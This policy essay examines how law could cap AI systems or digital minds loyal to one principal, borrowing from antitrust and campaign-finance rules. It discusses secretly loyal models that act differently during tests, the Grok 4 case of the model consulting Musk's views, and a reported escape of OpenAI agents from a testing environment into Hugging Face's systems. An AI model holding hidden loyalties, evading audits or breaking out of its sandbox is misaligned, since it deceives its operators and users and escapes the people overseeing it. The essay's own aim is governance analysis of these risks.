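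Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. The first is to predict how many customers each possible use, such as companions, secretaries and office workers, will attract. This gives a median of 4.8 million for 2030, but the top of the range is 2.3 billion. The second starts from the supply of AI chips. It gives 44 million if chip capacity grows moderately and digital minds get 0.01 per cent of it, and 508 million if growth is faster and they get 0.1 per cent. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050.

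The chip-based figures use Llama-2 7B as the benchmark for one copy. This is a small language model from 2023 that could not run a ministry. The figures also depend heavily on the assumed share of computing power that goes to digital minds. If digital minds got all the computing power, the 44 million would become 440 billion.

Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, whereas Forethought's copies work all 168. One of Forethought's copies therefore works as many hours as about 28 virtual friends, not counting any difference in speed.

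For somebody designing a cap, the number of digital minds a principal could run matters more than the number consumers will want, since a ruler replacing officials doesn't need customers. Shiller thinks computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on numbers, so a shortage of chips probably won't substitute for a cap. Shiller also expects the number of companions to depend on how many people there are to befriend, while the number of AI workers may not. In the unlikely scenarios with the largest populations of digital minds, most are workers and participants in simulations.

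Some of this labour may not come from digital minds. Shiller raises the possibility that a fairly small number of AI overseers will manage "legions of specialized tools" that show little sign of personality or agency. Something like this already exists. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, which its maker says can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. If a regulator counted only the agent in charge, a principal with 1,000 permitted copies could have 101,000 systems at work. A cap on minds would give principals a reason to build this way. Regulators could include the tools by capping working time instead.

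## How to tell engineered loyalty from ordinary obedience

A regulator could use a meter reading to estimate how much work a principal's copies do, but not to tell whether they would help the principal overturn an election. A licence for loyalty also needs a *trigger*, the fact about a system that makes the rule apply to it. Obedience is too common to be the trigger, since nearly all useful software obeys somebody.

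### Four kinds of loyalty

Most systems just carry out tasks. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one user, some tools and a shared goal, where the only question of loyalty is how best to help the user. Loyalty gets harder when an agent deals with other people on the user's behalf. The service Pine AI, for example, handles phone disputes over bills and subscriptions. The person on the other end may flatter the agent or invent a deadline to win a concession the customer never authorised, and a good agent won't give in. Human agents already owe this kind of partiality. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, notes that under agency law an agent acts for a disclosed principal and owes that principal a duty of loyalty.

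A system can also be loyal to an office or institution. Copies of a system loyal to a tax authority would serve whoever lawfully ran the authority, and would stop taking orders from a director on the day she lost the job. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) proposes loyalty to a community, which it defines as the sum of community ownership, alignment and control. The community would approve each use of the model and share the income, and the model's values would follow the community's consensus.

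Whether loyalty to an institution is good depends on the institution. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AIs committed to enforcing a treaty, constitution or law, whose exact copies would keep that commitment. They note that such minds could uphold minority rights or tyrannical rule.

Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for open loyalty to a named person. In one of its scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. The president could call this loyalty to the office, but that would be false if the systems kept obeying the same person after they lost an election.

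The remaining kind is undisclosed. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a specific person, company or state without its operators, auditors and users knowing. Some secret loyalties would produce one fixed action in rare circumstances, while others would have the model look for opportunities in every conversation and decide for itself what to do.

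*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones also need technical solutions. This may be too hopeful about open loyalties. In Forethought's scenario, the press protests and officials resign, but the courts let the president go ahead. A licence that covered only secret loyalties would not restrict that president.

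### A test by conflict

On most days these four kinds of loyalty look the same. A guard loyal to the minister and a guard loyal to the ministry both open the door for the minister. They behave differently once the minister's interests conflict with the ministry's.

Nobody appears to have published a legal trigger based on such conflicts. A regulator could put one together along these lines:

1. The developer names the system's principal and everyone else entitled to give it instructions, such as a board, a court or a successor.
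2. Testers set the principal's interest against the law, then against a third party, and then against another person entitled to instruct the system.
3. They repeat each situation with a different person in the principal's role.
4. The developer needs a licence if the system puts the principal first where the role doesn't justify it, or if it favours one person over others in the same role.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends testing likely principals against matched controls, and the repetition in step three adapts that suggestion. Without the repetition, testers could misread respect for an office as devotion to the person who holds it.

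| Kind of loyalty | Principal against the law | Principal against a third party | Principal against another person entitled to instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a task | Declines | Favours the principal by lawful means | Follows the agreed order of authority |
| To an office or institution | Declines, if the institution respects the law | Favours the institution by lawful means | Follows whoever lawfully holds the office |
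| Open, to a named person | Obeys the person | Harms the third party on request | Obeys the person |
| Undisclosed | May decline during a test | May act fairly during a test | May follow the declared principal during a test |

A personal assistant should be an easy case. If its user asks it to inflate an insurance claim, an ordinary assistant declines but still argues for the largest honest payment. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes a proposal for "law-following AIs", which would refuse illegal actions even on their principal's orders. An assistant built that way would not need a licence.

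But the party to worry about may be the developer rather than the user. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that the developer chose every feature the user relies on and can revise it later. It draws on an analysis by Gabriel and Keeling that treats alignment as an arrangement among four parties: the system, the user, the developer and society. An assistant that steers people towards its developer's overpriced products will seem harmless if testers only ask how far it will go for the user. They would also have to ask how far it will go for the developer. Consumer law is probably enough to deal with overpriced products, but an assistant that nudged fifty million voters towards its developer's preferred candidate would be a case for the licence.

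The test is too broad if favouring the principal over a third party is enough to require a licence, because every company's purchasing agent would then need one. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which deals with agents whose opponents hold different information, describes loyalty as "constrained helpfulness, not refusal". The agent should finish the job without revealing anything the other side could exploit, because it can't take back a disclosure. So a purchasing agent will always keep its employer's highest acceptable price from the supplier.

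Conflict with third parties should therefore count only when the agent does something that would also be wrong for a human agent, such as committing fraud or making threats. Most of those acts are already illegal, so this part of the test adds little where the law protects everyone. It would add more in a country whose ruler had stripped some people of legal protection.

Conflicts inside the company are more revealing. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* mentions a founder's agent that handles inquiries from possible buyers. Suppose an offer would enrich the shareholders but cost the founder her job. If the agent works for the company, it should tell the board, and hiding the offer would suggest personal loyalty. If the founder pays for the agent privately, its silence may be proper. Testers need to know who had authority over the agent, because they can't tell which case applies by studying the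 agent itself. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* reports the legal scholar Kolt's warning that the scope of an AI agent's authority can be hard to establish.

Getting the licence right matters most for security robots. Suppose a lawfully dismissed minister refuses to leave, and a court officer comes to the door with an order. If the robot keeps the officer out, it is loyal to the minister, but if it lets the officer in, it is loyal to the ministry or to the law.

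Suppose two authorities disagree about whether the dismissal was lawful. Forethought raises this kind of constitutional crisis and finds no obvious answer to what an AI should do. Whichever side the robot takes, the other will call it disloyal. Telling it to do nothing until the dispute is over wouldn't be neutral, because the minister would still be in the building. A test that uses only clear cases won't predict much about how the robot will act in disputed ones.

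The robot could also be wrong about the facts. Forethought notes that people could mislead AI systems about recent events. A robot that believed the court order was a forgery would turn the officer away, and the minister would stay in office. But the robot would do the same for any other minister, so the test would show no personal loyalty.

A system that follows the law can also help to build one that breaks it. In another of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction, after managers reject further ethical limits as bad for productivity. If it is legal to insert secret loyalties into the next generation of models, the system will do it when asked, and it would still pass a test based on today's law. A licensing law would partly fix this by making it illegal to create a loyal copy without a licence, so the system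 would have to refuse.

An upload, a person who now runs as a brain emulation, might start a second copy of herself to share her workload. The copy will probably care more about her projects than about a stranger's, since it has her memories and attachments. The test would give a strong positive result, although nobody engineered the copy's loyalty.

Selecting a mind for mass copying should require a licence, as should altering one, perhaps with an exemption for people who make a handful of copies of themselves. A rule that covered only alteration would exempt the method Shulman described for emulations, in which the principal looks for a suitably loyal person and copies them many times.

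The trigger should also cover changes to minds that already exist. Bostrom and Shulman worry that governments could coerce minds into loyalty, and that employers, religious authorities, political movements or even friends could press them to adopt "extreme loyalty" to a faction. An upload who gave in to such pressure from her employer would count as a loyal copy even if no other copies of her existed.

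### Grok 4 and the question of intent

A milder kind of favouritism has already appeared in a product. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, which shows its reasoning as it works. Users soon noticed it looking up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to Musk's views. In *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025), AFP confirmed the behaviour by asking whether to colonise Mars.

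Grok's written instructions did not tell it to do this. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then, knowing that xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the instructions within days. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company wrote that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the underlying model.

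The explanation is plausible, though it comes from xAI, the company that a more damaging explanation would hurt most. A model with a real secret loyalty probably wouldn't have announced its searches to the user. If xAI is right, Grok 4 also falls outside the definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, because nobody intended the behaviour. The paper still uses the case to illustrate what undisclosed favouritism can look like in a deployed system.

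The user was entitled to an answer, and Grok looked up its owner's views to give one. The test by conflict could have caught this. Testers could have checked whether Grok looked up the views of other company heads as often.

Intent is difficult to handle in a licensing rule. If the rule covers only intentional favouritism, a regulator has to prove what somebody at the developer was thinking, and developers will routinely argue that the model picked it up by itself. If behaviour alone is enough, a developer could commit an offence by accident. A fairer rule would require developers to disclose and correct favouritism whatever its origin, but penalise them only if it was deliberate or neglected.

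### Disclosure and audits

Current audits often miss undisclosed loyalty, so a clean result is weak evidence that a system has none. Much of the policy work in 2026 is about who should conduct audits and what developers should have to reveal.

Banerjee and Aarne offer the most detailed plan in *AI Integrity* (2026), which they wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US research organisation. They say an AI system has integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise its behaviour. They are concerned with systematic political bias, hidden behaviour triggered by a particular signal, and above all secret loyalties that need no signal. They doubted that current models were capable enough to scheme for someone in this last way, but thought that models might soon be.

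They recommend four things to the US government:

- It should run exercises in which expert teams attack AI companies' security and try to corrupt models. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.
- The standards agency NIST should write voluntary security standards. These would include a way to prove to users that a developer had trained a model on a particular published specification, the document that describes how the model should behave.
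- A new centre should let developers and security agencies share information about attacks.
- Government research agencies should fund work on detecting corrupted models, securing infrastructure and controlling systems that nobody can fully trust.

Proof that a model matches a published specification would be very useful to a licensing authority, which could then read the specification to learn whom the developer meant the model to serve. But if the specification requires the model to obey the president in everything, the proof will only confirm that it does. Banerjee and Aarne's plan deals with secret and unauthorised changes, so a government that openly ordered loyal robots could meet every standard in it. Newspapers and social media companies already enforce editorial policies, and Banerjee and Aarne think "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" are hard to tell apart even in human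 organisations.

Forethought asks for wider disclosure. Developers would always share their models' specifications with users and publish how well the models follow them. For military systems and AI research, several outsiders would see the full specification, and the public would see a redacted version. The outsiders would include legislators from every major party, so that one party could not secretly approve a private army for its own leader.

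Auditors also need enough authority. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

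The breach did not trigger mandatory reporting either. California's law covers "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk. A developer that discovered a secret loyalty before anyone was hurt might have nothing to report, so a licensing law would need a broader reporting rule. Goyal and colleagues also found that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access to a model with more data or computing power. Regulators could use this trade-off when negotiating with developers, but access mattered more for detecting manipulation or lies, which is closer to the task of a loyalty audit.

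Who employs the auditor also matters. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names the leaders of AI companies and state actors as the principals of most concern. Company leaders can reach the training systems and get round security rules, and their jobs will be among the last to be automated. Under a licensing scheme, the company would normally apply and the state would decide, which puts both of these groups in charge of the process.

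The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* examines the state's side of the problem. Every US body now in a position to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch. That branch has good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign power or an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to itself. It also buys the companies' products and controls export licences for chips, so developers may guess what it wants without being told. The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, to test whether models put the law and the Constitution above any official. This is close to a test by conflict. A president would also find this evaluator harder to control, unless the president's party controlled Congress too.

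### Consent that somebody has engineered

A defender of loyal copies might answer that the copies agree to their work. Bostrom and Shulman think that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They also think that designing an AI to have particular motives is not generally wrong. But they warn that consent may protect the AI very little, and they give two ways this could happen.

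A developer who wants a mind to accept constant work and early deletion can engineer its consent by training it until it says yes. The answer may be sincere, but the developer decided it in advance. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against creating a mind whose life will probably be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist. Otherwise a developer could excuse any amount of misery by designing the mind to approve of it.

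A compliant workforce can also arise without engineering, through copying and a labour market. Suppose one person in a million would work sixteen hours a day for bare subsistence. A human workforce of 100 million would include about a hundred such people, and they would have little effect on anyone else's pay. But if one of them is an upload who can copy herself, she can fill all 100 million jobs. Each copy agrees freely, at least at the start, and employers have no reason to offer anyone else better terms. The copies could then become what Bostrom and Shulman call "an enormous exploited underclass".

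One of their safeguards is a rule that an earlier saved state of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it. This would help an upload whose employer wanted to make her more docile. It wouldn't help a mind that had been docile since its first day of training, because there is no earlier state to consult. Nor would it help the compliant volunteer, whose earlier state would approve the changes.

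A licensing trigger based on power would catch some of this harm, since a ruler's police force might consist of copies built to accept their own deletion, but it would miss most of the rest. Suppose a million data-entry copies were spread across 10,000 unconnected firms, a hundred to each. They refuse illegal orders, deal honestly with outsiders and obey the courts, so they pass the test by conflict, and no firm has enough of them to threaten anybody. If they have moral status and their lives are bad, the harm is enormous, but the licensing authority would never learn of it. The same trigger would require a licence for fifty copies working as a president's bodyguards, even if they were contented.

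A cap on the number of copies could make exploitation worse, because an owner who can't add copies has a reason to work each one harder. A cap on total working time would at least remove that incentive.

Testers could also set the principal's interest against the copy's own and look more closely at any copy that never protected itself. But this test can't distinguish a mind engineered to want nothing except work from one that really enjoys its work, because neither would report a conflict. The result would also mean nothing for a system with no welfare.

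So this harm needs its own trigger, based on whether the mind is likely to have a good enough life. It would apply before anyone starts the copy, regardless of whom the copy will serve. Bostrom and Shulman place the duty to consider a mind's welfare on society, on the original developer and on whoever starts a particular copy. An upload who copies herself into a hundred million bad jobs is therefore one of those who owe the duty, and the employers asked only for her consent.

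## Limits set as a share of the total: the antitrust model

Once a test has identified the loyal copies, the law must still limit how many each principal may hold. A *share cap* sets that limit as a fraction of the total, for example 30 per cent of the loyal copies in a defined field. Competition law is the obvious model, because it has judged firms by their market shares since at least the 1960s.

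### The index and its thresholds

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of everyone in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single firm scores 100², or 10,000, while a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Because the index squares each firm's share, a firm with 40 per cent of the market adds sixteen times as much to the index as a firm with 10 per cent. When firms with shares of a and b per cent merge, the index rises by 2ab.

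The main US thresholds come from the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. The agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if its concentration index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. The firms can rebut the presumption with evidence, and a court decides disputed cases. This use of market shares goes back to a 1963 Supreme Court case about a bank merger. Lawyers are debating that case again, for instance at the Federalist Society's *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026).

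The thresholds have survived a change of administration. The FTC announced in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect, and one of its lawyers said in January that they were helping the agency assess mergers involving AI (Brown 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). Reason's *Meet the New FTC* objects that an approach based on market shares is out of date and neglects consumer welfare. That criticism has less force for loyal copies, where the worry is one principal's power over others rather than prices.

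In the European Union, a market share of 50 per cent has been enough to show that a firm is dominant, barring exceptional circumstances, since the Court of Justice's AKZO judgment of 1991. German law presumes that a firm is dominant at 40 per cent, and that firms are jointly dominant if three or fewer of them have 50 per cent between them, or five or fewer have two thirds. Firms can rebut these presumptions too. The law allows dominance but forbids abusing it, for example by shutting out rivals. EU merger rules are separate, and according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*, major reforms to them were due to be final by the end of 2026.

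### Seven principals and a 30 per cent cap

Suppose seven principals hold all the loyal copies in some field, one with 40 per cent and six with 10 per cent each. The index is 1,600 + 600 = 2,200, which does not by itself break any rule. But if two of the smaller principals were firms that wanted to merge, the index would rise by 200, and the US agencies would presume the merger illegal.

If a law cut the largest principal's share to 30 per cent and the other six split the rest evenly, each of the six would hold about 11.7 per cent. The index would fall to 900 + 817, or about 1,717, just below the US threshold.

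If the law only capped the index at 1,800, one principal could hold 42 per cent as long as all the others were tiny. A 30 per cent share cap would prevent that, but it would allow three principals with 30 per cent and one with 10, for an index of 2,800. A share cap would have to be about 18 per cent to guarantee an index below 1,800. For loyal copies, a share cap looks better than an index cap because it directly limits the principal who might overpower the rest. Under an index cap, it would also be unclear which principals had to reduce their shares when the index was too high.

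Getting from 40 to 30 per cent is difficult. If there are a million loyal copies in the field, the largest principal has 400,000. A firm that has to shed factories can sell them to a competitor, but a principal that handed over 100,000 loyal copies would be placing its own agents inside its rivals' organisations. It could instead shut copies down, but because that also shrinks the total, it would have to shut down about 143,000, which is a serious matter if they have moral status. It could also wait until the other six had grown from 600,000 copies to 933,000, which means a share cap gives the largest principal a reason to want the others to build more loyal copies.

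### Ceilings for banks and broadcasters

A few US laws set a ceiling on a firm's share. The best known, from 1994, applies to bank deposits. The Federal Reserve may not approve an interstate bank purchase if the buyer and its affiliates hold, or would then hold, more than 10 per cent of all insured deposits in the United States. A 30 per cent limit applies within a state, with more exceptions. A separate statute bars a financial company from taking over another if the combined firm would have more than 10 per cent of all financial companies' liabilities.

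The deposit ceiling is still in force, but the largest banks are above it. It applies only to acquisitions, so a bank can pass 10 per cent by attracting new customers (Fortune, 2023). JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were all over the limit by 2014, partly because each had rescued a failing institution during the financial crisis. The law exempts the purchase of a bank that is failing or in danger of failing. *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023) describes how JPMorgan, already over the limit, used that exemption to buy First Republic. PYMNTS reports on a bill that would require regulators to find explicitly that overriding the limits was essential to financial stability.

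A cap on loyal copies would face pressure for a similar exemption. If a large security contractor collapsed, someone would have to take over the copies it had guarding power stations, and the principal best able to do that at short notice would probably be the one closest to the cap.

The television ceiling prohibits one owner from holding stations that together reach more than 39 per cent of US households with a television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted in August 2026 to repeal it, and the repeal will take effect on 11 January 2027 unless a court intervenes (Federal Register, 2026). The commission will then review each deal separately to decide whether it serves the public interest. *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that opponents have asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to suspend the repeal, and that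 two trade groups have brought challenges in the D.C. Circuit.

The dispute over the broadcast ownership cap is about who may change it. Roll Call's *FCC opens door to larger local broadcast ownership groups* (2026) reports critics' view that the commission has no authority to lift the cap. The commission replies that Congress only told it to "modify its rules", and that a power to modify rules includes a power to modify them again. It voted two to one to repeal the cap. If a cap on loyal copies rested on an agency's rule, a president who appointed the agency's members might be able to remove it just as easily. Case-by-case review would offer little protection, since the same appointees would decide which principals deserved an exception.

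The television rule also shows that the effect of a limit depends heavily on how the share is calculated. The rule counts households that could receive an owner's stations, whether or not they watch, but it counts only half of the households reached by UHF stations. An owner with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78 per cent of households and still comply. A formula that discounted slow or low-quality copies could similarly let an owner exceed the nominal limit.

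### Which copies make up the total

Anyone calculating a share must first decide what it is a share of. US agencies often define a market by asking whether a single seller of a group of products could profitably raise the price by a small amount, typically 5 per cent. If too many customers would switch to something else, the agencies add those alternatives to the group and repeat the test.

This test doesn't work for a president's guards, because the people they might arrest are not customers who can switch suppliers. A closer equivalent would be to ask who could stop the copies if the principal misused them. Suppose a country has 10 million loyal copies, nearly all of which do office work. The president has 5,000 armed loyal copies in the capital, and other principals have 500 there. The president then has 0.05 per cent of all loyal copies, but 91 per cent of the armed ones in the capital.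 If 20,000 human soldiers stationed nearby would resist a coup, one could argue for adding them to the armed copies, which would lower the president's share to about 20 per cent. A 30 per cent cap would permit this force under the first and third ways of defining the total, but not the second.

The third definition depends on a guess about what the soldiers would do. It also gives the president a reason to keep 20,000 soldiers on the books who would never resist. In antitrust, too, the definition of the market often decides the case, so lawyers fight over it. But they can look at what customers bought when prices rose in the past, and there is no comparable record for coups by loyal copies.

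A share cap also needs a minimum size below which it does not apply. Without one, the first principal to start a loyal copy would break the cap, because that principal would hold 100 per cent of the total. If only four principals wanted loyal copies, they could not all comply with a 10 per cent cap, because their shares have to add up to 100 per cent.

### Growth from within

The most serious mismatch is that antitrust law mostly leaves firms alone when they grow by themselves. In the United States, a monopoly is legal if the firm got it through a better product, good management or luck. The government has to show that the firm acquired or kept its monopoly by improper means, such as contracts that shut out competitors. Merger rules don't apply to a firm that never buys another.

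A principal can start new copies from its own file, so it has no need to buy anyone else's, which would be risky. If a cap on loyal copies applied only to acquisitions, as the bank rule does, a principal could go from 5 to 95 per cent of the total without needing approval.

An older idea in antitrust would fit better. Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, recalls that the structuralists, who dominated US policy from the 1950s to the 1970s, favoured "no-fault monopolization", which would let the government act against a monopoly without proving misconduct. They thought that a concentrated market would lead to misconduct, and that misconduct was hard to police directly. The second reason applies strongly to loyal copies, since by the time a principal misuses them it may be too late for a court to act.

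A principal can break a rule of this kind without doing anything. After the cut in the earlier example, the largest of the seven principals has 300,000 copies out of a million. If one of the other six closes down, the largest principal's share rises to 34 per cent. The law could allow time to adjust, perhaps with a ban on starting new copies in the meantime. Broadcasting avoids most of this difficulty because an owner needs a licence to add a station, so the commission can check the owner's reach at that point. A regulator could make the same check if principals needed permission to start loyal copies.

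### Agreements between principals

Shares also reveal little about what principals might do together. After the cut to 30 per cent, the index is 1,717 only if the seven principals are independent. If the largest has an understanding with two of the others, the three control 53 per cent of the copies, and counting them as one raises the index to about 3,389. An *aggregation rule* might not help, because the three may have no common owner.

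Antitrust deals with this through a separate ban on agreements such as price-fixing. The agreement here might be much simpler, such as a promise by two principals to keep their copies in barracks while a third seized the parliament, and there would be no prices or sales figures from which to infer the agreement. The German presumption of joint dominance is a better model in one respect, because it adds up the shares of the largest few firms without requiring proof that they have agreed on anything. The three largest principals in the example would exceed its 50 per cent threshold.

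Some agreements between principals would be welcome, such as a promise that each will run fewer loyal copies, but competitors who agree to restrict output look like a cartel. The US currently has no guidelines on such cases. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) describes the inquiry they opened in February 2026 into what should replace them. The FTC took comments until 24 April. A law on loyal copies should exempt agreements to hold fewer copies and explicitly exclude agreements about how to use them.

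### Very large permitted numbers

A share cap sets no fixed limit on the number of loyal copies a principal can have. If a field contained a billion loyal copies, the low end of Forethought's range for a single AI project in 2030, a 10 per cent cap would permit each principal 100 million. If the total grew tenfold, so would the permitted number.

How much this matters depends on which danger the cap is meant to prevent. If the danger is that one principal will overpower the others, shares are roughly the right measure. But the argument from dependence concerns rulers who no longer need people. A ruler who could replace the entire police force with 200,000 loyal copies would gain that independence whether those were 50 per cent of all loyal copies or 0.02 per cent. Ten principals with 100 million copies each might deter one another quite well and still leave everybody else unable to refuse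 them anything.

One repair would be to limit a principal's loyal copies to a share of the number of people, such as 1 per cent of the country's human workforce. In a country with 100 million workers, that would be a million copies. The permitted number would then no longer rise when others built more copies. Since human workforces change slowly, this would in practice be a fixed cap.

### An index for AI agents

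The index already appears in one design for governing AI agents. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, a paper from April, describe an economy in which agents with different owners bid for tasks. Programs on a public blockchain enforce the rules, and each agent has a recorded link to a human who answers for it. To stop any one agent from taking most of the work, Ruan and Zhang calculate a fairness score from the index, with shares as fractions of 1 instead of percentages:

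fairness = 1000 × (1 − (HHI − HHImin) / (HHImax − HHImin))

HHImin is 1/n, the index when all n agents have equal shares, and HHImax is 1, the index when a single agent does everything. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1,000, and the default rule requires at least 600.

Ruan and Zhang say that this prevents any agent from getting more than about 63 per cent of the tasks once there are 15 or more agents. The formula allows slightly more. If one agent has share s and the others divide the rest equally, the fraction in the formula equals ((ns − 1)/(n − 1))², and a score of 600 means this fraction can't exceed 0.4. With 15 agents, s can be as high as 66 per cent. The limit falls to 63 per cent only when the number of agents is very large.

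Both figures are lax by antitrust standards. With 15 agents, a score of 600 corresponds to an index of 4,400 on the usual scale, more than twice the US threshold. The seven principals with an index of 2,200 would score 910, well above 600.

The rule also applies to agents rather than owners. If one person owned three of the 15 agents, and each of the three did a third of the tasks, the score would be 714. One owner could do all the work without breaking the rule, even though the rule is meant to stop people from dominating the bidding through multiple agents. This would be easy to fix, since the records already link agents to owners. If the score were calculated from owners' shares, it would be zero in this case.

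Ruan and Zhang planned to test the whole system with 200 agents, and in further runs with up to 1,000, some of them hostile. They left out the case most like a principal with loyal copies, in which a human owner deliberately orders agents to work against the system. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which sets out a related scheme, acknowledges that the index thresholds in its anti-monopoly rules are not based on any estimate of the harm from concentration. It also acknowledges that several large agent enterprises acting together could avoid penalties aimed at each one separately.

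### Will antitrust still work?

Crane thinks antitrust law, the source of all these thresholds, may not last. He argues that AI, robotics and related technologies can scale almost without limit, so a few enormous firms will probably dominate the economy. Those firms' AI systems will be able to collude or exclude rivals in ways that current prohibitions don't cover, and their technology will improve faster than the regulators'. He expects some form of regulation to replace antitrust eventually. Regulators might, for example, require a firm's AI to maximise social welfare and divide the gains among different groups. He calls the timing and shape of these changes highly speculative.

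If he is right, a share cap on loyal copies would be hard to enforce for the same reasons. But his alternative assumes that an AI's objectives are easy to read even though its workings are opaque, because somebody had to write the objectives down. Trained models don't fit this assumption well. Grok 4's written instructions didn't tell it to consult Elon Musk's views, and a secret loyalty wouldn't be written down either. A regulator could approve an army's written objectives, and the army could still be loyal to somebody else.

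Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute the prediction of concentration, at least for general-purpose AI models. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. AI looks like one because training a leading model is very expensive, while answering a question costs very little. But they argue that matching the leader six months later is cheap, and that several developers regularly do so and give the results away. They also think user data matters less than it did, because models now improve largely by practising in virtual environments built by engineers. This weakens the cycle in which more users lead to a better model, which attracts more users. They add that some market power may be useful, because the hope of temporary monopoly profits encourages innovation, and they suggest that for now the best response to market power in AI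 may be to do nothing.

On the supply of models, Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument, because they can point to developers already close behind the leaders. Crane considers a longer period and technologies besides AI, so he could still be right about the economy as a whole.

Goldstein and Salib's case against antitrust intervention does not count against capping loyal copies, because it concerns price, quality and innovation. In one future they describe, AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin margins but are still "immensely powerful". They also deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. Those markets may matter more for a cap, because a principal who gets the model for free still needs the hardware to run a million copies of it.

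## Limits set as a fixed number per person: the campaign-finance model

A *fixed cap* limits every principal to the same number of loyal copies, and unlike a share cap it does not rise when other people build more. US campaign-finance law, the obvious working example, has limited how much each donor can give since 1974, and some donors have looked for ways around the limits ever since.

### The limits and their figures

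The main tool is a *contribution limit*, which restricts how much one giver may hand to one recipient. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the federal rules, and the FEC's *Contribution limits* gives these figures for the 2025–26 election cycle:

| An individual's gift to | Limit |
|---|---|
| A candidate | $3,500 per election |
| A political action committee (PAC), which gives money to candidates and other committees | $5,000 per year |
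| A party's state and local committees | $10,000 per year, combined |
| A national party committee | $44,300 per year |
| A national party's special accounts, such as those for legal disputes and buildings | $132,900 per account, per year |

The limit applies separately to the primary and the general election, so a donor can give one candidate $7,000 in total. Gifts in kind count at their normal price, so a donor who lent a campaign a hundred copies of a digital mind for a month would probably have to count what hiring them would have cost.

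An *overall limit* restricts the total one donor may give to all recipients combined. The last federal one, for 2013–14, was $123,200. A *spending limit* restricts how much someone may spend on campaigning, wherever the money came from.

Stoetzer (2025), in *Contribution limits for 2025-2026*, explains that the FEC adjusts the limits on gifts to candidates and national parties every odd-numbered year, using the change in the cost of living since 2001. The $3,500 limit ran until election day, 3 November 2026, so the next adjustment is due in 2027. The $5,000 and $10,000 limits are not adjusted, so inflation makes them stricter every year.

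A cap on copies would instead loosen over time, because the same number of copies can do more work as software improves. Suppose the work one copy can do doubles every year, and a regulator adjusts the cap every two years. A cap that starts out equivalent to 1,000 human workers would be equivalent to almost 4,000 just before the next adjustment.

### Three Supreme Court cases

Congress passed the 1974 limits after a scandal over price supports for dairy farmers. The Nixon administration had decided against raising them, but the president changed his mind after meeting with industry leaders. He would announce the increase only if the industry reaffirmed a pledge of $2 million to his campaign, and the dairymen agreed. Lawyers call such an exchange of money for an official act *quid pro quo* corruption. Justice Elena Kagan retells the story in her dissent in the Supreme Court case *National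 Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (*NRSC v. FEC*, 2026).

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court upheld the limits on giving but struck down the limits on spending. It reasoned that a large gift can buy a favour from a candidate, and that a limit on gifts deals with that danger directly while leaving donors free to support the candidate in other ways. It found that a limit on spending, however, reduces how much people can say, because nearly every way of reaching the public costs money. The Court also refused to let the government restrict some people's speech to increase the relative influence of others, an idea it called "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", the constitutional guarantee of free speech.

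Harvey (2019) studied how a later ruling affected the politics of members of the House of Representatives, and concluded that the Court's reason for treating gifts and spending differently has little empirical support.

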